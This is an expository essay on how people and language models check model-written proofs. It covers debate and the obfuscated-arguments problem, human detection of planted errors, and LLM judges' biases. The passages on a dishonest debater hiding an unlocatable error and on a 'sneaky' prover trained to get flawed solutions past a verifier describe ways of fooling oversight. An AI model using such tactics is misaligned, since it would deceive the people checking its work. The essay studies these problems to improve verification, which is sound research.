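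The first error in a model-written proof tends to come early. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 34 tasks from robotics papers. Each task was to prove that a route-planning algorithm's result is never worse than the best possible route by more than a certain factor. GPT-5.2 judged the proofs against the published ones, and human researchers checked its judgments. The first error came on average 24% of the way through a proof when the models had no hints, and 31% when they were given useful lemmas and the correct factor.

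The early position of the first error in the models' proofs may mostly reflect how many errors there were. The models made nearly 500 errors in 136 proofs without hints, or about 3.6 per proof. If four errors fall at random places in a text, the first comes on average a fifth of the way through. There is also some evidence that models are especially weak at the start of a proof, since Yang and colleagues found that they often misread the problem early and then built on the misreading.

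A reader who catches the first error can stop about a quarter of the way through the proof. If they miss it, they go on to read the remaining three quarters, which may rest on a false claim. By far the most common error was an unsupported inference, where the stated reason wasn't enough to establish the next claim. Readers can easily mistake this for an ordinary gap.

### Checking without reading everything

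Spot checks are likely to miss a single error in a long chain of reasoning. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a reader who samples 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. Computer scientists have devised cleverer ways to check a long argument while reading very little of it.

One way to check a long argument is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. One model breaks its argument into parts, and the other picks a part to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed part until they reach a single step, which the judge checks. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,000 steps to one. The judge can ignore the other 999 because the opponent, trying to win, would have attacked any that looked worse.

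Debate works only if the opponent can find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains an error, but neither debater knows where. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, and so that the argument is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. To win, the opponent has to pick the range that contains one, and for large enough numbers no publicly known method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

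Here the judge could run the quick test, but most arguments have no such shortcut. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't locate an error, obfuscated arguments will win, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting good long ones too.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't need to know where the error is, because it can express doubt by lowering every probability slightly. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 0.999, the conclusion's probability falls to about 0.37.

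The debate protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, but only under a condition called stability. Roughly, this means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the answer much. A long proof in which every step is essential seems to fail this condition badly, since lowering the probability of each step from 1 to 0.999 can take the conclusion from certain to less likely than not. The protocol looks more promising for conclusions with several independent lines of support.

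A checker can test a probabilistically checkable proof without searching for the error. In 1992 computer scientists proved that anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form, which the checker tests by reading a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof that is properly encoded. If the statement has no proof within the length allowed, the checker has at least a one-half chance of rejecting any text it is given. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of a false acceptance to less than one in a million.

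The method encodes the proof so that any error spreads over the whole text. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if you compare them at a random point, they almost certainly differ. Similarly, two different polynomials, which are sums of powers of x, can agree at no more than 100 points if neither has a power above 100. Out of a million points, they therefore differ at 999,900 or more. The encoding turns the proof into values of polynomials like these and adds information that lets the checker test whether the values fit together.

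None of this works on prose, because a wrong "therefore" affects only one place in the text and a random sample will probably miss it. To get the encoding, someone first has to write the entire argument as a formal proof, which an ordinary program can usually check in full. Aaronson notes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that probabilistic and interactive proofs had found uses in cryptography, including some cryptocurrencies, but not in mathematical research.

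## How well people find errors in a model's reasoning

Most people who read a language model's reasoning aren't specialists in its subject, and few go through it line by line. Some researchers who study these readers plant an error in the reasoning and count how many readers report it. Others ask readers whether the model's answer is right, and measure whether seeing the reasoning improves their judgment.

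### Errors planted in an explanation

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgments. They took 400 scenarios from an existing collection, each with a picture, a short text and a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote step-by-step explanations. A newer model and two people then confirmed that the original explanations contained no errors.

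The researchers left some explanations without errors and put one error into each of the others. The error was an omission of an important premise or inference, a contradiction within the explanation, or a hallucinated detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Every scenario came in two versions, one with the verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite verdict, for a total of 800 items. Each of 800 online workers saw one item, said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

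| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A reader reporting no error is only weak evidence that an explanation is complete. Suppose half of the explanations have no errors and half contain an omission. When a reader reports no error, the chance that the explanation contains an omission falls only from 50% to 42%. If the errors are contradictions instead, the chance that the explanation contains one falls to 27%.

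Readers probably find omissions harder to detect because they fill the gaps without noticing. Sometimes they are right to fill them, which makes it debatable whether every missed omission was a failure. But omissions, which readers are worst at detecting, were the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models.

The experiment also varied the tone. Confident explanations used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", while neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests". The confident wording cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39%. That would lower a 69% chance of reporting an error to about 58%, and a 39% chance to about 28%. Readers' agreement and trust hardly changed. Because the estimate covers both clean and altered explanations, it shows that a confident tone makes readers less ready to object, but not that it makes them worse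 at telling good reasoning from bad.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), and readers who reported an error tended to trust the system less. These correlations alone don't show what caused what. Readers who dislike a verdict may look harder for mistakes in the argument, or finding a mistake may make readers dislike the verdict. Contradictions lowered agreement by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, so errors seem to affect agreement, though not by much.

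Park and colleagues chose moral judgment as a worst case because readers can't work out the right verdict independently, as they could with a sum, and bring strong opinions of their own. They also asked everyone outright whether the reasoning contained an error, which may have made these readers more alert than people usually are. I expect the difference between omissions and contradictions to carry over to other subjects better than the percentages do.

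### Whether the reasoning helps readers judge the answer

A mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of what readers think, so researchers can measure whether a model's reasoning leads readers to judge the answer correctly. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability. A rater (a person or another model) judges whether an answer is correct, either from the question and answer alone or with the model's reasoning as well.

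Counting correct verdicts would be a misleading way to measure how well raters find errors. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time without detecting any errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without seeing the reasoning. In each group, they compute the share of answers the rater judged correctly with the reasoning, then average the four shares.

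Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, with these results:

| Model's answer | Verdict without the reasoning | Number of answers | Correct verdicts with the reasoning | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Correct | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |
| Right | Mistaken | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Correct | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Mistaken | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The balanced score is the average of the last column, 0.68. A rater who accepted everything would get shares of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, the same as guessing. But that rater would be right about 90 answers, two more than the rater in the table.

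Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates, who had all passed a placement test, judge answers to competition problems for strong high-school students. There were 40 answers, ten from each of the four groups, so half were wrong. Each undergraduate judged eight answers without the reasoning and eight others with it. Their accuracy was 83.6% without the reasoning and 80.9% with it.

The study is too small to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that justifications can hurt. In each condition, nineteen students made eight judgments each, 152 in total, so the two accuracies correspond to 127 and 123 correct judgments, a difference of four. The reasoning gave these students no visible help, probably because they could solve many of the problems themselves.

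Reasoning helped much more when the rater was weak. Three language models judged the same 40 answers without working on the problems first. They were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw the reasoning. People who can't solve the problem might benefit in the same way, but the study didn't test such people. Zhu and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations raised people's confidence in wrong answers even when the explanations added no information.

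The rest of the study used model raters instead of people. On the 40 answers that both groups rated, the models agreed only moderately with the students, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Using these raters, Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest balanced scores, while OLMo2-7B, a small and much less accurate model, often had the highest. The difference came mainly from wrong answers, where the stronger models' reasoning was less likely to reveal the mistake.

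One possible reason is that training makes bad reasoning more convincing. Zhu and colleagues gave the same grade-school arithmetic problems to versions of another small model, Tulu3.1-8B, from several stages of its training. They looked at the wrong answers that raters had accepted without seeing the reasoning. Before the model learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, showing raters its reasoning led them to reject 71.7% of those answers. Afterward, it led them to reject 60.2%. The researchers suggest that this stage of training made all the responses more fluent and removed cues that something was wrong.

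But stronger models also make different mistakes. They get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on harder questions, where anyone would have more trouble spotting them. The balanced score adjusts for difficulty only roughly, by separating the answers that raters could judge unaided from those they couldn't. Both explanations may be true, and either way a better model's errors are rarer and harder for a reader to find.

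Two ways of rewriting the reasoning improved the scores. For mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase compares the reasoning with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to show inconsistencies. For factual questions, oracle-rephrase adds the results of an outside fact check. Changing the style of the reasoning or matching its expressed confidence to the model's actual reliability made no consistent difference. So the improvement came from new information, and a reader of the rewritten text relies partly on the source of that information. That reader would be misled if, for instance, all the model's attempts shared the same mistake.

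### Training a model to write for its checker

Another approach is to train the model to write reasoning that is easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), building on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues.

The game has a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The researchers first train the verifier to predict whether a written solution is correct. They then train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The new solutions go into the next round of the verifier's training, and the cycle repeats. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier's training data would include few well-disguised errors,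 and the verifier might learn to accept anything written in a certain style.

Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's and were more likely to miss its errors. A reader can't tell from the text of a solution which prover wrote it.

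The helpful prover, trained to write for a weak checker, was somewhat less accurate than a prover trained only to get correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax. But OpenAI reported that people short of time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model heavily optimized for correct answers as when judging solutions from less optimized models.

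The models behind these results are now outdated, and using grade-school problems made the method easier to apply. The researchers knew every answer, so they could tell the verifier which solutions were wrong. People most need help checking new proofs, but nobody knows in advance whether those are correct.

A later study by Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhu and colleagues, similarly found that how verifiable a chain of thought is doesn't correlate with how accurate it is. Zhu and colleagues' own comparison of seven models was even less encouraging. They call training models directly for verifiability an open problem, two years after the prover-verifier experiment.

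### What specialists add

A specialist can catch errors that a careful reader without the same knowledge would accept. One false claim that sounds reasonable is that if every function in a sequence is continuous, the function they approach must be continuous too. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous for x from 0 to 1. As the power grows, their values approach 0 for every x below 1 and stay at 1 when x is 1, so the limit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. The claim becomes true if the functions approach their limit uniformly, which means roughly that they get close to it everywhere at once.

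Anyone trained in mathematical analysis knows that the claim is false as stated and what condition would make it true, and has probably seen students make the same mistake in proofs. A reader without that training would have to find the error alone, in a passage where nothing looks suspicious.

For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. To check a doubtful step, they sometimes built a rigorous argument, sometimes reasoned informally, and sometimes tried examples. An example can settle the matter quickly, as N = 5 does for the flawed version of Euclid's proof about primes.

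Weber also found that the mathematicians read a proof differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. This makes sense for human authors, since a professional who skips a step has usually thought about it. But readers can't assume the same of a language model because it writes in a professional style.

Expert readers also disagree about what counts as a proof. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians were divided, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. So at least some of the disagreement was about whether the supposed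 flaw mattered enough to reject the argument, and wasn't due to carelessness.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts agree about proofs written by language models. Five models attempted 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Three experienced graders of graduate mathematics marked the proofs separately, without knowing which model wrote each one. Each grader gave every proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted that mark into a verdict of correct or incorrect.

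Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.83. If two graders each accept half the proofs, they would agree on 50% by chance, on 74% at a kappa of 0.48, and on 91.5% at a kappa of 0.83. On that assumption, the pair that agreed least would reach different verdicts on about one proof in four, even though each grader had a specialist's reference solution to compare against.

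Eleven problems are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the disagreement may come from partly correct proofs, which one grader could round up and another down. Still, these were textbook exercises with known solutions, and readers of a new proof have no such solution to compare it with.

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which leading mathematicians supplied questions from their own fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five of its ten attempts were likely correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI had been confident in another attempt that experts judged to be wrong, and several were still under review.

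### OpenAI's 722 papers

Eight months later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI gave specialists far more to read when it published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 unsolved problems, in fields from geometry to computer science. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that a result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

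OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It can be harmless, but it can also invalidate a proof. For example, x² − y² factors into (x − y)(x + y), but x² + y² has no such factors among the real numbers, so a proof that needs the factors fails once someone corrects the sign. Noticing the wrong sign takes patience more than expertise, but working out whether the proof still holds can take both.

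金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements or clarified assumptions. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and withdrew papers it couldn't fix. The article doesn't report whether a person or a program found the sign error, so the case isn't evidence for or against people's ability to find such errors.

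The 17 papers that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4% of the release. That figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only problems found within days. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in new mathematics. A bigger worry is that the papers depend on each other, as the withdrawals showed. The release includes a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10. A specialist would have to check those results as well as the argument itself.

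According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers included code in Lean, which lets a computer check the proofs, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. Someone has to read the papers without Lean code to check whether they are correct.

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, said that mathematicians would need years to make sense of the results. Specialists quickly started on some of them, and Leech and colleagues link to the number theorist Frank Calegari's October 8 digest of several results. But there seems to be no public count of how many of the 722 papers an expert has read in full.

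The writing also slows readers down. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University describing a senior colleague who tried to read the paper about one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a similar experience with the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for much of her career. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even finding a nearly best solution is hard. The release contains a proof, along with a Lean version, and Moshkovitz began reading the paper that evening. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used "despite impossibility results", which are theorems showing that certain methods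 can't succeed. A reader who didn't know those theorems would have had no reason to question the use of the earlier work.

Moshkovitz wrote that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and Astra put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

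## Language models as checkers of reasoning

Moshkovitz asked language models to explain proofs. Researchers also ask them whether proofs are correct, mostly because specialists are scarce and models are cheap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about a sixth of a cent per verdict from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The usefulness of such a verdict depends on how often the model accepts flawed proofs.

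### How the checkers work

In the simplest design, a language model reads the whole proof and judges it. The prompt contains the problem, the proof and instructions to look for errors, and the model writes an explanation and a verdict. The prompt may also contain a reference solution, a proof already known to be correct.

A grader marks a proof using a rubric, which lists what each part of the proof is worth and what to deduct for each kind of mistake. Researchers who need a yes or a no then choose a cutoff. Grayzel, for instance, used the International Mathematical Olympiad's 0 to 7 scale and counted 6 or more as a pass.

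A process reward model scores each step separately. It takes in the problem and the reasoning up to a given step, and typically outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely that step is to be correct, given the steps before it. Suppose four steps get 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95. Multiplying them gives the whole solution a score of 0.28, and the low score on the third step shows where to look for an error. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide a search, or to reward a model during training.

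The labels used to train checkers originally came from people. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. They found that a checker trained on labeled steps did better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

Reasoning can be correct at every step without proving the statement in question. For example, a list of unrelated true equations could pass every step check. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Verify to Amplify* that their mathematical model of step checking doesn't test whether the reasoning makes progress toward an answer.

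Long chains of thought cause a different problem because they contain false starts and abandoned ideas. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had one model condense each chain to the steps that lead to the answer, then trained another to find the first wrong step in the summary. They used this checker on a training set filtered only by final answer, and estimated that 7% of the solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. However, the model that writes the summary can repair a bad step, and the checker then approves an argument that the original model never wrote.

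### A test that became too easy

In ProcessBench, a test from 2024, a checker must identify the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that every step is correct. The test no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. When Wu and colleagues asked only whether a solution contained an error, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max-Preview and gpt-oss-120b all scored between 95% and 96.2%.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons. The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that didn't reason at length before answering, and those models made more elementary mistakes than newer ones do. All the problems also have a definite final answer, which makes them easier to check than proofs. On a harder test that they built from newer models' solutions, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 96.2% to 75.6% for detecting whether a solution contained an error, and from 84.7% to 57.9% for finding the exact step.

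So a checker's score on one generation of models can badly overstate how well it will do on the next.

### Model judges and human experts

Many language models are too generous when used as judges. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs under two rubrics, one modeled on an undergraduate course and one that let the writer skip steps a specialist would find trivial.

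On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave marks up to 0.18 higher than the experts' on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of those they failed (22.5 of every 32.3), which makes it little better than no judge. Llama's marks were the most inflated of those that Gonzalez and colleagues highlight, and newer models may well be stricter.

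Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, studied why language models miss errors when judging proofs. They gave six models olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded, but no reference solutions. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct proofs with its accuracy on flawed ones, so that a model couldn't score well by rejecting everything. The averages ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

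Two failures were common in all the models. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Other times it identified a missing justification, made one up, and accepted the proof as if the writer had supplied that justification. As with human readers, filling a gap is a mistake only when the proof itself should have filled it.

Stricter instructions reduce false acceptances but can make the judge worse overall. One prompt that demanded step-by-step checking brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also led them to reject so many correct proofs that the averaged accuracy of GPT-5.2 dropped by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suspect that judges following this prompt reject a proof when a step looks wrong on its own, missing the later part that resolves the difficulty.

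The researchers got better results by using several prompts that check for different things. With the strictest single prompt, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. With 12 prompts, it found the right error at least once in 137. These counts are approximate, since another model identified the "right" errors and the researchers inspected only 15 of its annotations. Because models tend to fill gaps in proofs, one of the prompts tells the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

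Some of the 12 prompts reject many correct proofs, so a model can find an error with one of them and still judge proofs poorly. To make a usable judge, Naik and colleagues combined 12 runs and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. Verdicts also became more repeatable, with three judgments of the same proof all matching 92.0% of the time, up from 76.8%.

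Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and introduced flaws, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points. They tested 20 models on the resulting 48 solutions. Two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades, but the annotators gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Because there were so few solutions, and people designed the errors, the finding that the humans agreed more closely is more informative than the size of the gap.

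In all of these studies, people or other models supplied the verdicts that were treated as correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided this by having a program check proofs written in their simple formal language. The program ignores small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. Its results showed that strong models often choose a good overall strategy but make invalid inferences while carrying it out. Excessive length can't explain these errors, since the problems and proofs typically take up only a few pages.

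In some explanations, the models also contradicted themselves, shifted their standards of correctness, or reversed their verdict partway through. On a task where models had to fill gaps in proofs about equations, many were far more confident than their accuracy justified, so keeping only the confident answers would not reliably remove the wrong ones.

### Majority and unanimous votes

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Grayzel tested a panel of three on 1,000 human-graded, olympiad-level proofs. Of these, 341 were good enough to pass and 659 weren't. The judges were cheap models that anyone can download, and each saw a reference solution. The counts below are calculated from the rates Grayzel reports.

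| Who has to accept the proof | Flawed proofs accepted (of 659) | Correct proofs rejected (of 341) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 63 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 120 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 183 | 16 |
| At least two of the three | 107 | 30 |
| All three | 45 | 76 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority prevents 62 false acceptances but causes 46 more correct proofs to be rejected. The share of accepted proofs that are flawed falls from about one in four to about one in seven. Unanimity is the better rule when accepting a flawed proof does more harm than having to recheck a rejected one, as is usually the case in mathematics.

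The panel's advantage over its strictest member, DeepSeek, is smaller. The unanimous panel accepts 18 fewer incorrect proofs than DeepSeek alone but rejects 12 more correct ones, and Grayzel found that the difference in overall agreement with the human graders could be due to chance.

### If the checker needs checking

All these designs face a regress, because the checking model's reasoning also needs checking, as does the reasoning of any model added to check it. The way a language model generates text does not guarantee that a step is valid when the model writes "this step is valid."

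One reply is that checking is easier than proving, so a model can be trustworthy as a checker before it is trustworthy as an author. This is clearly right for derivations but only partly right for prose, because a checker that has to fill gaps is doing some of the proving. Naik and colleagues' results give this reply some support, because the smaller models were much closer to the leading ones at judging proofs than they usually are at solving hard problems.

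But the task is much easier with a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have. Grayzel's best cheap judges did as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when all of them had a reference, while Naik and colleagues' smaller models lagged without one. Grayzel suggests that the reference saves the judge work.

Another reply is that several checkers can catch each other's mistakes if their errors are independent, but in Grayzel's data they clearly weren't. DeepSeek accepted 9.6% of the flawed proofs, gpt-oss-120b 18.2% and Gemma 27.8%. If those errors were independent, all three models would have accepted about three of the 659 flawed proofs (0.5%), but all three accepted 45.

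Some of that overlap is harmless, because a proof that human graders gave 5 out of 7 counts as flawed here, and it would be unsurprising for all three judges to accept it. But the judges probably also share blind spots, since Naik and colleagues found the same two failure modes in every model they tested. Each additional judge of the same kind would then help less, and an opponent in a debate could have the same blind spots.

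The most convincing reply is that researchers can measure a checker's reliability without verifying its reasoning. They can run it on proofs already known to be valid or invalid and count its mistakes. This ends the regress if those proofs were judged by something other than another model, such as a group of experts or a proof-checking program.

A measured error rate holds only for proofs similar to those tested, and ProcessBench shows how quickly proofs change. How reliable a verdict is also depends on what share of the proofs are correct. Grayzel's unanimous panel accepted 78% of correct proofs and 7% of flawed ones. If only one proof in ten were correct, as might happen with attempts at unsolved problems, about 44% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed, even with those same acceptance rates.

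### What learning theory says about learned checkers

Balcan and colleagues summarize an earlier result in learning theory, from 2025, about programs that learn to check reasoning from labeled examples. If the examples and the later test cases come from the same fixed source, a program can learn to find the first error accurately from a fairly modest number of examples. That number grows with the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate checkers is. Learning a perfectly sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong step, can take a number of examples proportional to the number of candidates, which is usually far larger.

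Suppose, as a toy example, that there are a million possible steps, all equally common, and exactly one is wrong. Each of a million candidate checkers rejects a different step, so the set of checkers has a VC dimension of only 1. A learner that accepts everything needs no examples and is wrong once in a million steps. But a learner that must never accept the wrong step has to reject every step that an expert hasn't yet approved, so it needs hundreds of thousands of examples before it accepts even half of the correct steps.

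The assumption of a fixed source often fails in practice, because a model changes what it writes when a checker gives it feedback. *Verify to Amplify* therefore allows the reasoning to arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. After the learner judges each piece, an expert tells it where the first error was. Balcan and colleagues find the best possible trade-off between false acceptances and rejections of correct steps, and show that allowing one more false acceptance can sometimes prevent any number of wrong rejections. In the toy example, a learner allowed no false acceptances might reject 999,999 correct steps, while a learner allowed one can accept everything until the expert corrects it, making only one mistake.

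They also prove that a checker can turn a weak author into a strong one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct next step, and its tries are independent. It would complete a 20-step argument correctly about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a perfect checker checks each step and the model gets up to 50 tries per step, the chance of completing the argument rises to 90%.

False acceptances do much more harm here than false rejections. A checker that rejects half of the correct steps only makes the model try more often. But if 10% of the model's attempts at a step are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, an accepted step has a 92% chance of being right (0.1 out of 0.109). All 20 steps of an argument are then right only 18% of the time, and more tries don't raise that figure.

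These theorems assume an expert who is right about every step, so they don't remove the regress. They offer a way to get more out of limited expert attention. Balcan and colleagues show that a small set of correct solutions to each problem, collected in advance, can sometimes replace the expert during training.

### The 940-page draft

The regress is much less of a problem when a model reports an error in a specific place, because a specialist can read that passage and decide whether it is wrong without trusting the model. When a model reports that a long proof is correct, a person has no particular step to check.

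On November 20, 2026, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Masullo wrote the draft without AI. He had worked on it for about 12 years, and Vakil and Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, had planned to have experts check it before any announcement, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). They released it early because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a proof found with Claude that day.

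According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. Reading 940 pages in that time would mean reading almost two pages a minute. Conrad had already been reading the manuscript closely for months.

财联社, citing a summary by the mathematician John Baez, reports that the problems included a key calculation that might be wrong and an inference that didn't hold. The part that should have drawn the final conclusion contained only placeholder text. Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof, according to IANS (2026), and Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

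This is good evidence that models can help people find errors quickly in a very long argument, but the draft was an easy test. Masullo said it wasn't ready to circulate and was known to contain many errors. It's also unclear from the reports how many false alarms the readers had to discard, or how many errors the models missed.

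## Translating written reasoning into formal logic

Language models that check proofs tend to repeat flawed reasoning and fill gaps they should report. Some researchers therefore use a model mainly to translate the sentences of an argument into formulas, and an ordinary program then checks whether each conclusion follows. Such a program can be sound, but it can't check whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences.

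### From sentences to a solver's verdict

A language model splits the text into steps and translates the premises and each step's conclusion into first-order logic. To test a step, a program adds the negation of its conclusion to the premises and runs an SMT solver such as Z3, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so the premises entail it. If they can, the step doesn't follow. Sometimes the solver runs out of time without an answer.

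*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) works through an example from P-FOLIO, a dataset that adds human-written derivations to the logic problems in FOLIO. The example is about a laboratory's monitors, including one called LG34. In the formulas, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

| Line | In English | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premise 1 | Some monitors in the lab are made by AOC | ∃x ∃y (LabMonitor(x) ∧ AOC(x) ∧ ¬(x = y) ∧ LabMonitor(y) ∧ AOC(y)) |
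| Premise 2 | All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices | ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)) |
| Premise 3 | A monitor cheaper than its original price has a resolution of 1080p | ∀x (Discounted(x) → A1080p(x)) |
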